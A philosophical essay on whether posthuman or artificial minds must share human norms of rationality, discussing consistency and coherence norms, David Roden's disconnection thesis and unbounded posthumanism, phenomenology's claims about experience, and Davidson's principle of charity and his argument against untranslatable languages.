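# Whether Posthuman or Artificial Minds Must Share Human Norms of Rationality

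## What rationality norms are and what being bound by them means

A rationality norm is a standard by which a belief, an inference or a choice counts as correct or mistaken. People apply such standards when they object that someone has contradicted herself, ignored evidence, or refused to do what is needed to get a result she wants. Philosophers disagree about whether the same standards would apply to every possible mind, including artificial minds and those of descendants whom technology might transform. Some hold that nothing could count as a mind without roughly meeting them. David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, argues that reflecting on our own case does not justify this claim.

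Suppose a traveller accepts that today is Sunday (p) and that if today is Sunday, the last train leaves at nine (if p then q). Yet she denies that the last train leaves at nine (q) and plans to catch one at ten. Almost anyone would say she has made a mistake. It is much less obvious what kind of mistake it is, or whether it would be a mistake for every possible mind.

### The norms

The traveller breaks the norm of consistency, which forbids beliefs that cannot all be true together. A more demanding norm, deductive closure, requires believing whatever follows from one's beliefs. If she had never thought about the train, she would have failed to accept q without rejecting it, and her beliefs would have been consistent but incomplete, breaking only the second norm.

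Taken literally, closure is impossible to obey. "Today is Sunday" entails "today is Sunday or pigs can fly," along with endless similar claims. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that it would be unreasonable for a thinker with limited time and memory to clutter her mind with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, which reviews his objections, includes the case of an arithmetical truth whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. Defenders of closure usually limit it to the consequences that a thinker notices or cares about. Consistency is also doubtful in some cases. An author may firmly believe every claim in her carefully researched book and also believe, on excellent evidence about books, that it contains an error somewhere. Those beliefs cannot all be true, and it is hard to say which of them she ought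 to give up.

Probabilistic coherence handles the author's case better. It replaces outright acceptance with degrees of confidence, or credences, and requires them to obey the laws of probability. Suppose the traveller is 90 per cent confident that today is Sunday, and 90 per cent confident that either it is not Sunday or the last train leaves at nine. She gives each premise a 10 per cent chance of being false, so she must be at least 80 per cent confident that both are true. Together they entail that the last train leaves at nine, so she must be at least 80 per cent confident of that too, and a confidence of 10 per cent would be incoherent. With a hundred premises at 99 per cent each, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero, so the author can coherently trust each sentence and still expect a mistake.

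Belief should also fit the evidence. If the traveller's phone shows Saturday, she should not believe that today is Sunday, even if that belief is consistent with her others. Finally, a person who intends an end should intend the means she believes necessary to it. If the traveller intends to catch the last train, believes that she must leave the café by half past eight to catch it, and does not intend to leave by then, she is irrational in a practical way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) lists further candidates, including circular preferences, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

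Most of these norms are structural, meaning they concern how attitudes fit together, but the norm about evidence is substantive. Way (2022), in a review of Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, defines substantive rationality as responding correctly to reasons, for instance by believing what one's evidence supports or making sensible decisions. To judge whether the traveller should think it is Sunday, we have to know what she has seen and heard, but we can see that her three beliefs clash without knowing anything about her, the railway or the calendar.

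That difference matters for unfamiliar minds because a being with other senses and interests will have other evidence and reasons, so what is sensible for it to believe or do may have little in common with what is sensible for us. But three beliefs that clash seem to do so in any mind that holds them. Structural norms are therefore the natural candidates for norms that all minds share. A large proviso is that these norms apply to beliefs and intentions, and a mind might have neither.

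Some philosophers doubt that structural norms are a separate kind. They say a clash between beliefs is wrong simply because no evidence could support all of them at once, so at least one must be unreasonable. This explains the traveller's case, but it works less well where the evidence permits more than one credence. Suppose the evidence allows a credence in rain of either 0.6 or 0.61, and hence a credence in no rain of either 0.4 or 0.39. Someone who combines 0.61 with 0.4 has two credences that are each reasonable but add up to more than one. Fogal and Worsnip defend a deep distinction between the two kinds of rationality in *Which Reasons?*, and cases like this are a good reason to keep it.

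Philosophers also dispute how much a structural norm requires. On the "narrow-scope" reading, anyone who believes p and believes that if p then q is required to believe q. On the "wide-scope" reading, they are required only not to keep the clashing combination of beliefs. The traveller could end the clash by accepting q, by doubting that it is Sunday, or by doubting the timetable. On the narrow reading, a man who believes that he is Superman, and that Superman can fly, is required to believe that he can fly. The wide reading avoids this awkward result. It also leaves more room for minds unlike ours, because two minds could start from the traveller's three beliefs, repair them in opposite ways, and both comply.

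### Four senses of "bound"

The claim that every mind is bound by the norm against the traveller's combination of beliefs can mean at least four things.

The claim that a norm binds a creature can be constitutive, meaning that a creature that did not at least roughly comply would have no such beliefs. The usual comparison, which goes back to the philosopher John Searle, is between traffic law and chess. A driver who runs red lights is still driving, but somebody who keeps moving rooks diagonally despite her opponent's objections is no longer playing chess. Constitutive norms have to leave room for error, since people do contradict themselves, and some philosophers argue that a requirement nobody could break would not be a requirement. William Taschek, writing on the logician Gottlob Frege, argues that the minimum is a capacity to recognise one's own and other people's logical mistakes on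 reflection, perhaps with prompting. If the traveller sees her mistake when a friend sets the three claims side by side, she has that capacity. If she considers all three with full attention and feels no pull to change any of them, then on this view she does not really believe all three, whatever she says.

Worsnip has proposed something similar for structural norms in general, that a thinker can hold conflicting attitudes only if it has some disposition to revise them once the conflict is in plain view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality mentions possible counterexamples in people who accept a non-classical logic and knowingly hold contradictory beliefs. It would be odd to say that these people have no beliefs on the matter, but a constitutive norm strong enough to rule out every alien mind may imply this about some logicians.

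An interpretive claim is about what an onlooker can make sense of. Someone who hears the traveller assert all three things will suspect that she is joking, or that she means something peculiar by "if", before concluding that she believes them. If nearly everything she said were like that, the onlooker could not work out what she believed, or whether she believed anything. She might still have a mind that the onlooker cannot read. The influential philosophers of mind Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett left much less room for that possibility, because they tied having thoughts to being open to interpretation. Roden's *On Reason and Spectral Machines* presents Dennett as holding that a thing really has beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its behaviour at length by ascribing them to it. Anyone who accepts this can infer the constitutive claim from the interpretive one, while others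 need a separate argument for it.

The instrumental claim, which is easier to state, is that an agent that breaks the norm does worse by its own goals. The traveller, for example, will miss her train. This claim needs no theory of what beliefs are, but whether it holds depends on the agent's goals and circumstances. A traveller who would be just as happy to sleep in the café loses nothing. Philosophers often defend probabilistic coherence by pointing out that a bookmaker could sell an incoherent agent a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. Critics reply that only a bookmaker who knew the agent's mind could do this, and that the losses are a symptom of incoherence and do not explain what is wrong with it.

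The last idea is authority, the claim that the traveller ought to comply even if she never does and even if her lapse does her no harm. *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?* finds one source for such an "ought" in Frege. Logic by itself is descriptive and implies only that the traveller's three beliefs cannot all be true. Combined with the rule "don't judge what isn't true", which is not part of logic, it implies that she ought not to hold all three. If that is right, the norm applies to every mind whose judgements are subject to the standard of truth, whatever the mind is made of and however badly it reasons.

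Philosophers dispute this authority even for humans. John Broome and Niko Kolodny ask what reason anyone has to be coherent, beyond her reasons for each individual belief. Southwood, in *Vindicating the Normativity of Rationality*, replies that this demand is misplaced, because failing to find an independent justification for rational requirements should not shake our confidence that they bind us, any more than a similar failure should in the case of morality. Others object that the authority of coherence is less self-evident than that of morality. Anyone who claims that coherence has authority over all possible minds must also address this dispute about humans.

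Evaluating a system against a norm does not show that the norm binds it, though the two are easily confused. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), a paper on AI systems, distinguishes systems that norms govern from those that observers only evaluate against them. A timetable program that outputs "Sunday", "on Sundays the last train leaves at nine" and "the last train leaves at ten" has failed by our standard, but we cannot tell from its output alone whether that standard is in any sense the program's own.

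None of these four claims is about how a given mind actually reasons. People and pocket calculators both get seven times eight right, but by quite different processes. Similarly, a machine in the traveller's position might never reject q, even though its process is nothing like human inference. A person may also be bound by the norm in all four senses and still violate it repeatedly. How similarly two minds work is an empirical question, and they may work very differently even if they share every norm on the list.

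### Speculative posthumanism

*The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) gives an account of what would make a future being something other than human. It starts from a 1993 essay in which the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that technology for creating greater-than-human intelligence would end human dominion over the planet. Roden draws from this a weaker claim, which he calls speculative posthumanism, that descendants of current humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. This claim does not require runaway growth of intelligence or specify a date.

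"Descendants" has a broad meaning here. Roden points out that humans already live in a system of tools, languages, institutions and domestic animals, and that they and the system depend on each other. For example, people need numerals and routines stored in their culture to multiply large numbers. He calls this whole system the Wide Human, and it includes anything that both relies on it and contributes to it, even toothbrushes and pet pigs. Something is a wide descendant of humans if a technically mediated process produced it, and if the cause of that process was either a part of the Wide Human or another wide descendant. Wide descent can therefore continue through any number of generations. Edited children, uploaded minds and synthetic organisms could all qualify, and so could a machine designed by an earlier machine.

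Most wide descendants are not posthuman, because they remain inside the Wide Human. According to the disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if technical alteration has taken it out of the Wide Human, or it is a wide descendant of something that left in this way. The criterion is the capacity to act independently. Roden compares the split with the birth of a species. On one standard account, a population becomes a new species when it stops interbreeding with the old one, and nobody has to identify an essence that it has lost. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, adds that only agents can disconnect, since otherwise every discarded phone would count as posthuman. He deliberately requires little more of an agent than the capacity to keep itself going and make use of the world.

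This account defines posthumanity by independence, not by how strange a mind is. Roden's earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, used the name "disconnection thesis" for the possibility that humans could neither understand posthuman lives nor measure their value. Under the later definition, an AI system that people build, power, maintain and use is not posthuman, however alien its internal workings. Roden said this about the AI of 2013, and the same reasoning applies to any later system in the same position. A colony of robots that had permanently escaped human control could think exactly like humans and still be posthuman. The question about artificial minds therefore overlaps with the question about posthuman ones but is not the same.

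The definition is hard to apply precisely. Disconnection can happen by degrees, and Roden concedes in the 2018 paper that his thesis gives no criterion for telling when it has happened.

Speculative posthumanism differs from two positions with similar names. It claims only that posthumans could exist, and they might be worse than us or impossible to compare with us. Transhumanism is the ethical view that using technology to enhance capacities such as intelligence or empathy is a good idea. Critical posthumanism is about the present. Its proponents think our entanglement with technology has already discredited the humanist picture of a self-contained, autonomous subject. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, associates this view with Katherine Hayles, Donna Haraway and Cary Wolfe.

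Roden describes some possible posthumans who could not make the traveller's mistake. He imagines descendants who share a rich but non-linguistic medium of thought, stop needing language, and so lose the ability to form propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is Sunday or wanting the train to be late. They would not accept or reject propositions, or do anything else to which the norm of consistency applies. His more extreme example is the hyperplastic agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself. Roden rejects bounded posthumanism, his name for the view that any agent must meet the conditions of human agency and that we can know this in advance. If that view were correct, we could already rule out such beings as impossible.

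## Bounded and unbounded posthumanism

Nobody has met a posthuman, so any claim about what all posthumans must be like needs an argument that does not depend on observing one. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden reconstructs such an argument on behalf of his opponents. Let C be the constraints on thought and action that they believe hold for every agent.

1. Every agent satisfies certain constraints, C.
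2. If an agent knows that it is one, it can correctly infer that C holds for every other agent too.
3. Human agents know that they are agents.
4. So humans can correctly infer that all agents satisfy C.
5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.
6. So humans can correctly infer that posthumans would satisfy C.

For example, if C included a constitutive norm of consistency, we could know today that no posthuman would knowingly and calmly hold the traveller's three beliefs about Sunday and the last train.

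Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, and line 6 follows from lines 4 and 5. The other lines are assumptions. Roden needs no argument for line 5, because he stipulates that only agents can leave the Wide Human. Line 3 is hard to deny, although *Note on Anthropocentrism* (2020), a blog essay on Roden's book *Posthuman Life*, raises the possibility that science will show that our behaviour was never really action. Line 1 adds less to the argument than it seems to. Nobody can correctly infer a falsehood, so anyone who accepts lines 2 and 3 is already committed to line 1. Someone could also accept line 1 and reject the argument, by holding that all agents share some constraints but that thinking about our own case cannot tell us what they are.

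The argument therefore depends almost entirely on line 2, which allows an agent to work out from its own case what holds for every agent. The usual method is a transcendental argument, which starts from something we do, such as acting or communicating, and asks what must be true for that to be possible. Suppose such an argument showed that humans could not act without a shared language. This would support line 2 only if a shared language were necessary for agency itself, not just for human agency.

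Research on general intelligence has the same difficulty. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) proposes constraints on any general intelligence while treating human intelligence as the only example available to study. The paper acknowledges a risk of mistaking human features for necessary ones. It defends causal reasoning and symbol grounding (connecting symbols to what they stand for) more strongly than embodiment or social intelligence, which may be necessary only for humans.

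The word "agent" is also a problem, because the argument is valid only if the word has the same meaning throughout. In Roden's minimal sense, line 5 is unproblematic, but line 2 is hard to believe, because I can't obviously infer from my own ability to maintain myself whether every self-maintaining system avoids contradictions. If an agent is instead a being that acts for reasons and can answer for them, line 2 becomes more plausible. But then accepting line 5 means assuming that posthumans would be such beings, which is the point in dispute.

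### Wennemann's posthuman persons

The philosopher Daryl Wennemann uses the demanding sense. *Will the Posthuman Age be Postmoral?* (Wennemann 2013) summarises his book *Posthuman Personhood*, in which he separates biological humanity from moral humanity, or personhood. He argues that all biological humans are persons because they belong to a kind of being that is capable of agency. But a robot might in principle be a person too, because the idea of a person who is not biologically human contains no contradiction, unlike the idea of a married bachelor.

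Wennemann's account of personhood is Kantian. Roden describes him as holding that agency is the ability to justify one's actions by reasons and shared norms. On this view, persons can examine their own lives and surroundings as members of a community. Roden concludes that, if Wennemann is right, posthuman agents would be social and arguably linguistic, however odd their bodies or habits.

The account allows posthumans to have many kinds of body but restricts the kinds of mind they can have. Roden uses "posthuman possibility space" to mean the set of histories through which posthumans could feasibly arise. If Wennemann is right about agency, this space includes histories that end in robot citizens but excludes those that end in capable, solitary agents with no language or shared norms.

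Wennemann's view may be less restrictive than this suggests, however. *The Concept of the Posthuman* (Wennemann 2016) allows that technology might produce beings with greater intelligence and no moral sense. His theory limits which beings count as persons, and it limits what posthumans could be like only if every agent must be a person. A bounded posthumanist could guarantee this by refusing to call anything else an agent, but that definition would not make the solitary machines any less possible or any less able to escape human control.

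Wennemann also objects that Roden's account "seems to break the bounds of sense", because it tries to conceive of something beyond our ability to conceive. He asks whether we could recognise a posthuman person who fell outside all our categories of personhood. Part of this worry is easy to answer, because we can refer to a thing by its relation to us without being able to describe it, as when someone asks about "whatever is making that noise". Roden picks out posthumans in this way, by their departure from the Wide Human.

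It is harder to say what makes such a thing an agent, and Roden's 2018 paper presents this as a dilemma. If there are agents that we could never recognise as agents, our criteria do not cover all of them, and it is unclear what we mean by the word. If every agent must be recognisable to us, human habits of recognition, which may be parochial, limit what can count as an agent. Roden does not escape the dilemma, and ends with a version of his view in which the concept of an agent is "maximally indeterminate". This is a serious weakness, because the claim that such agents could exist then has very little content.

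### Warrant and possibility

Roden defines unbounded posthumanism as the claim that reflection gives us no warrant to set limits on posthumans in advance, so we must find out what they are like by observing them, making them or becoming them. But he also claims that there could be posthumans outside the limits his opponents propose. In *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016), he writes that we have reason to believe there might be "radical aliens" among the possible posthumans.

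The claim about warrant does not entail the claim about possibility. An ancient Greek could have reflected on water all his life and found no reason to think it must contain hydrogen. Yet many philosophers, following Saul Kripke, hold that nothing without hydrogen could be water. Similarly, language might be indispensable to agency for reasons that only neuroscience or engineering could uncover. The limits that bounded posthumanists describe would then exist, but we could not discover them by reflection alone, as bounded posthumanists suppose we can.

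The reverse entailment does hold. If an agent that violates C is possible, then C does not hold for every possible agent, so nobody can correctly infer that it does.

"Possible" is ambiguous as well. Wennemann borrows Kant's distinction between conceptual possibility, which requires only a coherent concept, and real possibility, which also requires consistency with the laws of nature. He considers non-human persons conceptually possible but says we do not know whether they are really possible, because we do not know how the brain produces consciousness. The same caution should apply to radical aliens. Roden's possibility space contains only histories that could feasibly happen, so a coherent description of an alien mind does not show that such a mind belongs in it.

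Few of Roden's arguments could establish the claim about possibility. The disconnection thesis can't establish it alone, since he concedes that a thing can be independent of us and still intelligible to us. He also argues against Davidson, who ties thought to interpretation, and Robert Brandom, who ties it to shared linguistic practice. These arguments, like his argument about experience, each challenge a supposed source of knowledge about agents. If they succeed, we lose our justification for believing in the limits, but the limits might still be real.

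Roden's argument from the hyperplastic agent could prove more than his others, because one really possible counterexample would refute the bounded view. But he is also most tentative about this argument. He calls the example "salutary not demonstrative" and allows that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in worlds like ours.

Roden is less careful near the end of *On Reason and Spectral Machines*. He argues that we have no warrant for requiring every serious intelligence to take part in discourse, and infers that the space of possible intelligences is "notionally far larger and stranger" than the rationalist philosophers Ray Brassier and Reza Negarestani can accommodate. This follows if he means the space of minds that we have not ruled out, but not if he means the space of minds that could really exist.

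### Experience as a source of limits

One of the oldest ways of trying to support line 2 is to reflect on experience. Kant argued that to experience objects at all, a mind must order sensory input in space and time and bring it under concepts such as cause. But he says in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that we cannot judge whether other thinking beings perceive under the same conditions of space and time. He gave such concepts a wider scope.

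Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology, which studies experience from the first-person point of view, and looked for the conditions under which anything can appear to a subject. Someone who walks round a table gets different views but experiences a single table. To do so, she must connect the present view with earlier ones and anticipate others. Husserl concluded that the structure of our awareness of time is a condition of experiencing any object.

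Martin Heidegger began instead from everyday life. Thompson (2014) explains in *Phenomenology and Naturalism* that Heidegger thought we always find ourselves in a world that already has meaning for us, and that we encounter even nature as science describes it within that world. If these conditions apply to every agent, posthumans would have to experience time much as we do, or inhabit a world of meanings like ours.

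Roden questions the evidence for such claims. Phenomenologists can claim special authority only if reflection reveals the structure of experience, so that the only way to correct a bad description is to reflect more carefully. In *Nature's Dark Domain*, Roden argues that some features of experience are "dark", meaning that having them gives us no understanding, even implicit, of their nature. They can still affect what we feel and do, and psychologists can study them. In *Posthuman*, a short blog post, he distinguishes this thin, epistemological sense of darkness from a thick one in which dark experience eludes theory in principle. His case against phenomenology needs only the thin sense.

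Roden's simplest examples are fine differences of pitch and colour. People can tell apart very similar tones or hues when they are presented together, but cannot reliably classify them when they come one after another. Listeners can on average discriminate more than a thousand frequency differences across the range of hearing. Even trained musicians can identify far fewer musical intervals, and when identifying them they often overlook mistunings about as large as the smallest difference a listener can notice. For colour, Roden compares about ten million discriminable differences with about thirty colour words. That comparison is a little unfair, since we can recognise shades we have no name for. The important point is the failure of recognition, because a listener who cannot recognise a pitch difference when it recurs cannot use her memory of it to check a description.

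Experience can be dark without containing hidden detail. The psychologist George Sperling showed people twelve letters and numbers for 50 milliseconds. They reported seeing all or nearly all of them but could identify only about four. They may have experienced more than they could report, or overestimated how much they experienced. Roden leaves both options open, and the subjects could not tell which was true by reflecting.

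The philosopher Alva Noë argues that concepts can pick out even the finest shades of colour. Someone looking at a blue patch can think of "all blues lighter than this one", and so refer to shades she could never identify again. Roden replies that this assumes the finest shades are related in the same way as the coarser ones she can recognise, which she cannot check. Some qualities also lack a simple ordering like that from darker to lighter. He compares eight seconds of *Concret PH*, a composition by Iannis Xenakis made from tiny grains of sound, with its first second looped for the same length of time. He suspects that most listeners would notice the repetition without being able to identify the structure that the loop leaves out. This is plausible, though he reports no test of it.

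Forgetting a shade of blue poses little problem for Kant's or Husserl's theories. Time matters more, because Husserl's theory of objects depends on it. To hear a melody rather than a string of separate notes, a listener must hear the present note, retain those just past and anticipate what is coming. Husserl says that each present moment passes continuously into retention. On Roden's reading, this continuity requires every stretch of time, however short, to have the same threefold structure.

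Roden asks how reflection could show that our awareness of time is continuous. A continuous stretch can be divided without end, and no finite listener can inspect all the parts. A film looks continuous although it consists of separate frames, and our awareness of time might likewise have gaps too small to notice. Reflection could not rule out such gaps even if there were none. Roden concludes that continuity is a theoretical posit that Husserl's account needs, and that the decision whether to accept it should rest partly on other sciences.

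Husserl's defenders can answer that we do not need to inspect infinitely many parts, because we grasp a rule by which the present becomes the past. We know in the same way that the counting numbers never run out. Roden's objection survives this answer because, although we can define the counting numbers by a rule, whether experience follows a given rule at every scale is a question of fact.

The phenomenologists have a better reply. In a review of the collection containing Roden's paper, Thompson finds Roden's discussion of dark phenomena illuminating but denies that it limits phenomenology to supplying data about what introspection reveals. He says phenomenology can also provide concepts and models for understanding nature. Roden replies in *Evan Thompson on Dark Phenomena by David Roden* (2014) that he never denied this, only that reflection can give "future proof" grounds for claims about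 what is invariant in experience.

A paper by Matthew Ratcliffe, which Thompson also discusses, strengthens the reply. Ratcliffe argues that any inquiry into what is the case presupposes a grasp of the difference between something's being present and its being absent, doubtful or imagined. A psychologist measuring pitch discrimination relies on this grasp, so her results could hardly show that she lacks it. Reflection might therefore reveal some broad conditions of inquiry even if the details of experience remain hidden, just as one can know that a proof needs premises without knowing what happens in the brain of someone who follows it.

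This is a good reason not to conclude that reflection tells us nothing just because some experience is dark. But it is not enough to support line 2, because Ratcliffe's condition applies to inquirers, and a thing might keep itself going and use the world without inquiring into anything. Ratcliffe also describes how the experienced space of possibilities changes in schizophrenia, so its form varies even among humans.

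Michael Wheeler offers a compromise. He uses phenomenology to study what it is to be an agent and cognitive science to study which mechanisms make agency possible, and he allows answers about mechanisms to change our view of what agency is. For instance, he draws on Heidegger's idea that a human agent always meets the world through a field of meaning that her culture has prepared for her. Roden replies that if such claims are open to scientific revision, they cannot set limits in advance. He adds that we do not understand the experience of time well enough to know that every serious agent must have a culturally prepared world.

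He is right that a revisable limit is not the kind that bounded posthumanism needs, but it could still be a sensible guide. *Note on Anthropocentrism* recommends something similar. Adapting an idea of the philosopher Richard Rorty, it proposes that we start from the human concept of agency because it is the one we have, without giving it a privileged place in the order of things. Someone who followed this advice might expect posthumans to experience lasting objects, but she would treat this as a reasonable guess, not something she knows must be true, and would give it up if a counterexample turned up.

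### Dark experience and the norms of inference

Roden's argument has little effect on the norm that the traveller breaks. She believes p, believes that if p then q, and denies q. In classical logic, if her first two beliefs are true, then q is true and her denial is false, so at least one of the three must be false. This reasoning doesn't depend on what believing feels like or on whether time is continuous. Gaps in her awareness of time also wouldn't make her any less likely to miss her train.

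Dark experience might limit our knowledge of the norms of inference, or it might hide the traveller's mistake from her. Some phenomenologists hold that our concepts have implicit entailments that reflection can bring to awareness. If we knew the norms only in this way, the limits of reflection would also limit our knowledge of them. But Roden's examples of dark experience concern pitches, colours, timbres and time, and none suggests that the traveller's mistake is hidden from her in the way that a fine shade of blue is.

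The other place is Worsnip's test for having conflicting attitudes at all, which depends on how a thinker responds once the conflict is "in plain view". If we understand our own awareness poorly, we may not know exactly what "in plain view" means even for us, and it will be harder to say for an unfamiliar mind. We could still show the traveller the conflict and see whether she changes her mind.

However, the norm of consistency applies only to minds that have beliefs. Phenomenology could extend it to every agent by showing that all agents must experience a world of objects and make judgements about it, but if Roden is right, reflection on human experience cannot show this. Davidson started instead from what it takes to interpret a speaker.

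## Interpretation, charity and alien logic

Suppose a linguist meets a stranger whose language nobody has ever translated and whose culture she knows nothing about. She can only watch what he does and note which sounds he makes in which circumstances. Davidson used the term "radical interpretation" for working out from such evidence both what a speaker means and what he believes. He cared about it because anything the linguist must assume to succeed might be true of every speaker. If so, we could know something about posthuman speakers before meeting any, without relying on reflection about human experience.

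### Radical interpretation

A stranger sometimes says "ploo", and a linguist can tell that he is sincere. She could work out what the sentence means from what he believes at that moment, or the reverse, but at the start she knows neither. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson escapes this circle by holding either belief or meaning steady while studying the other.

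Davidson holds belief steady. The linguist notices that the stranger accepts "ploo" when, and only when, it is raining near him. She assumes that he is usually right about the weather, and guesses that "ploo", as he uses it, is true if and only if it is raining nearby. Without that assumption, her evidence would equally fit the theory that "ploo" means "it is dry" and that he is wrong every time. On Davidson's view, looking inside the stranger's head would not settle the matter, because no strict laws connect beliefs with physical states (a doctrine he called anomalous monism).

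People also reinterpret the words of speakers of their own language to avoid attributing strange beliefs to them. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson imagines a friend who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, but if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more probably uses the word "yawl" in an unusual way.

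According to the principle of charity, an interpreter must take most of a speaker's beliefs to be true and coherent by her own standards. Davidson says charity is "not an option", meaning that interpretation requires it, because until a linguist has matched a good number of a stranger's sentences with conditions in the world, she has nothing to count as a mistake. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, follows Davidson's later work in dividing the rule into two principles: coherence, which requires the stranger's beliefs, desires and actions to mostly fit together, and correspondence, which requires his beliefs about his surroundings to be mostly true.

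Rationality norms enter only through coherence, which is also better supported than correspondence. Ludwig points out that someone deceived by Descartes's evil demon could reason perfectly and still be wrong about almost everything around her, so rationality does not guarantee true beliefs about the world. The linguist must assume correspondence to begin interpreting the stranger, but this need does not by itself make the assumption true.

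In *Rational Animals*, Davidson argues that any creature that can think must be largely coherent. Nobody can believe that a cat went up an oak tree without believing a good deal about cats and trees, though no fixed list of further beliefs is required. Davidson also holds that a thought with a different place in the network of logical relations would be a different thought. He concludes that "radical incoherence in belief is therefore impossible" and that having even one propositional attitude requires "a largely correct logic". On this view consistency is a constitutive norm, part of what it is to have beliefs, so it would apply to posthuman believers as much as to human ones.

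### How much agreement charity needs

Davidson gives no figure for how much agreement is enough, and it is hard to see how he could, since beliefs cannot be counted. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he first says that a good interpretation maximises agreement, then decides that "optimises" might be a better word, because some disagreements damage an interpretation more than others. An interpreter can tolerate disagreement about theory more easily than disagreement about what is obvious. She can also accept more easily that a speaker is wrong about how things are than that he is wrong about how they look to him, and she can hardly ever accept that he is wrong about his own beliefs.

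An interpreter can also attribute local irrationality, but doing so can take more support. Davidson describes a man pulling on both ends of a rope. We would need a lot of support to say that he wants to move the rope in two incompatible directions, but none to say that he is trying to break it. Mistakes also become harder to identify as they accumulate. Davidson gives the example of ancient people who are said to have believed that the earth was flat. We think of the earth as one of several large, cold bodies circling a hot star. If they believed none of this, Davidson says, it is uncertain whether their belief was about the earth.

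That example seems to me to prove less than he wants. The ancients walked on the earth, dug it and sailed across it, and that is surely enough to make their false beliefs about the earth. If so, charity leaves room for very large disagreements. A posthuman could reject our physics, our ethics and most of our history, and we could still interpret it by starting from agreement about rain, rocks and simple inferences.

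What counts as obvious depends on the senses, however. A being that perceived only magnetic fields would be most reliable about things we need instruments to detect. The linguist could use those instruments, but she would have to guess which features to measure before she could match any of the being's sentences with them.

A similar problem already arises with software. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human assessors, so we have some idea how to interpret its final output. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output of 13,483 means. The bank tells her the number means nothing by itself. Cappelen and Dever argue that theories that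 explain content by a system's relations to the outside world are too centred on humans, and they try to adapt these theories to AI.

The interpreter also has no neutral standard of rationality to apply. In an essay on the concept of the self, Davidson says that the standards he uses to understand others are his own and that "there can be no appeal beyond them". If he wonders whether he has judged one person fairly, he can ask another, but he must interpret the answer by the same standards. This makes it hard to tell whether charity reveals what all minds have in common or only what we require of a mind before we will interpret it.

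### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett also connects belief with interpretation, but he starts from prediction. To take the intentional stance towards something is to work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its nature and situation, and to predict that it will act on them. Ludwig gives the example of predicting where someone's body will be at noon tomorrow. Calculating this from physics is hopeless in practice, but the prediction is easy if we know that she intends to keep a lunch appointment. The second method works only if she is roughly rational. If she drew no conclusions from her intention about where to go, knowing it would not help us predict where she will be.

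Roden reports that, for Dennett, a frog catching flies or a robot running a maze has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well enough. Davidson requires more than predictive success. In *Rational Animals* he describes an observer who can explain the movements of a heat-seeking missile only by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The observer may have good reason to suppose this, given what he knows, but he is wrong, because the desire belonged to the people who built the missile and the missile lacks the wide range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have.

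Dennett's view therefore places few limits on what posthumans could be like. Their behaviour would have to fit some set of goals and beliefs, but they would not need language or a society. It is less clear what he should say about a very successful agent that nobody can predict by attributing goals and beliefs to it. He could appeal to better interpreters than us, though Roden objects that "interpretable in principle" means little until someone says who the interpreter is.

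### The argument against untranslatable languages

An interpreter who follows the principle of charity will never find a speaker whose beliefs and concepts are radically unlike her own. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson argues that the idea of such a speaker does not even make sense. He rejects the view that other cultures, or scientists of other periods, might have systems of concepts that cannot be translated into ours. He notes that people who defend this view still translate the systems they discuss. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

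Davidson assumes that having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, and that two languages express the same scheme if speakers can translate between them. An entirely alien scheme would then need an entirely untranslatable language. Davidson thinks that any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity is not speech. But he thinks this claim needs an argument, since otherwise it is only a decision about how to use the word "language".

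Davidson first considers one way such a language might come to our notice. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Small differences between neighbouring languages have added up to a total failure of translation. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. The Saturnian might tell us so, but then we ought to wonder whether we had understood him correctly.

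This answer is too hasty. If our translations from Saturnian have worked for years in trade and engineering, we need a specific reason to doubt them here. Charity itself requires us to assume that Saturnians are usually right about familiar matters, including what their neighbours are saying. We could also watch them receive a message from Pluto and act on it successfully.

Davidson's main argument does not depend on this example. To call something an untranslatable language, he says, we need a way to tell that it is a language without translating it. Philosophers have offered two kinds of test. Under the first, something counts as a language if it organises the world or our experience of it. But only a collection can be organised. Someone told to organise a closet, but not the shoes and shirts inside it, would not know what to do. If an alien language sorts things differently from ours,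 we can explain the difference only by picking out things that both languages are about, and then we are already translating. If it organises experiences, those will be events that we also pick out in familiar ways, such as losing a button or hearing an oboe.

The other kind of test is whether a language, or the theory its speakers hold, fits the world or the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory, so an alien scheme would be one that is "largely true but not translatable". He argues that this makes no sense by appealing to the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence in it, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the quoted sentence. Davidson takes this requirement to express our best understanding of truth,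 and concludes that we do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.

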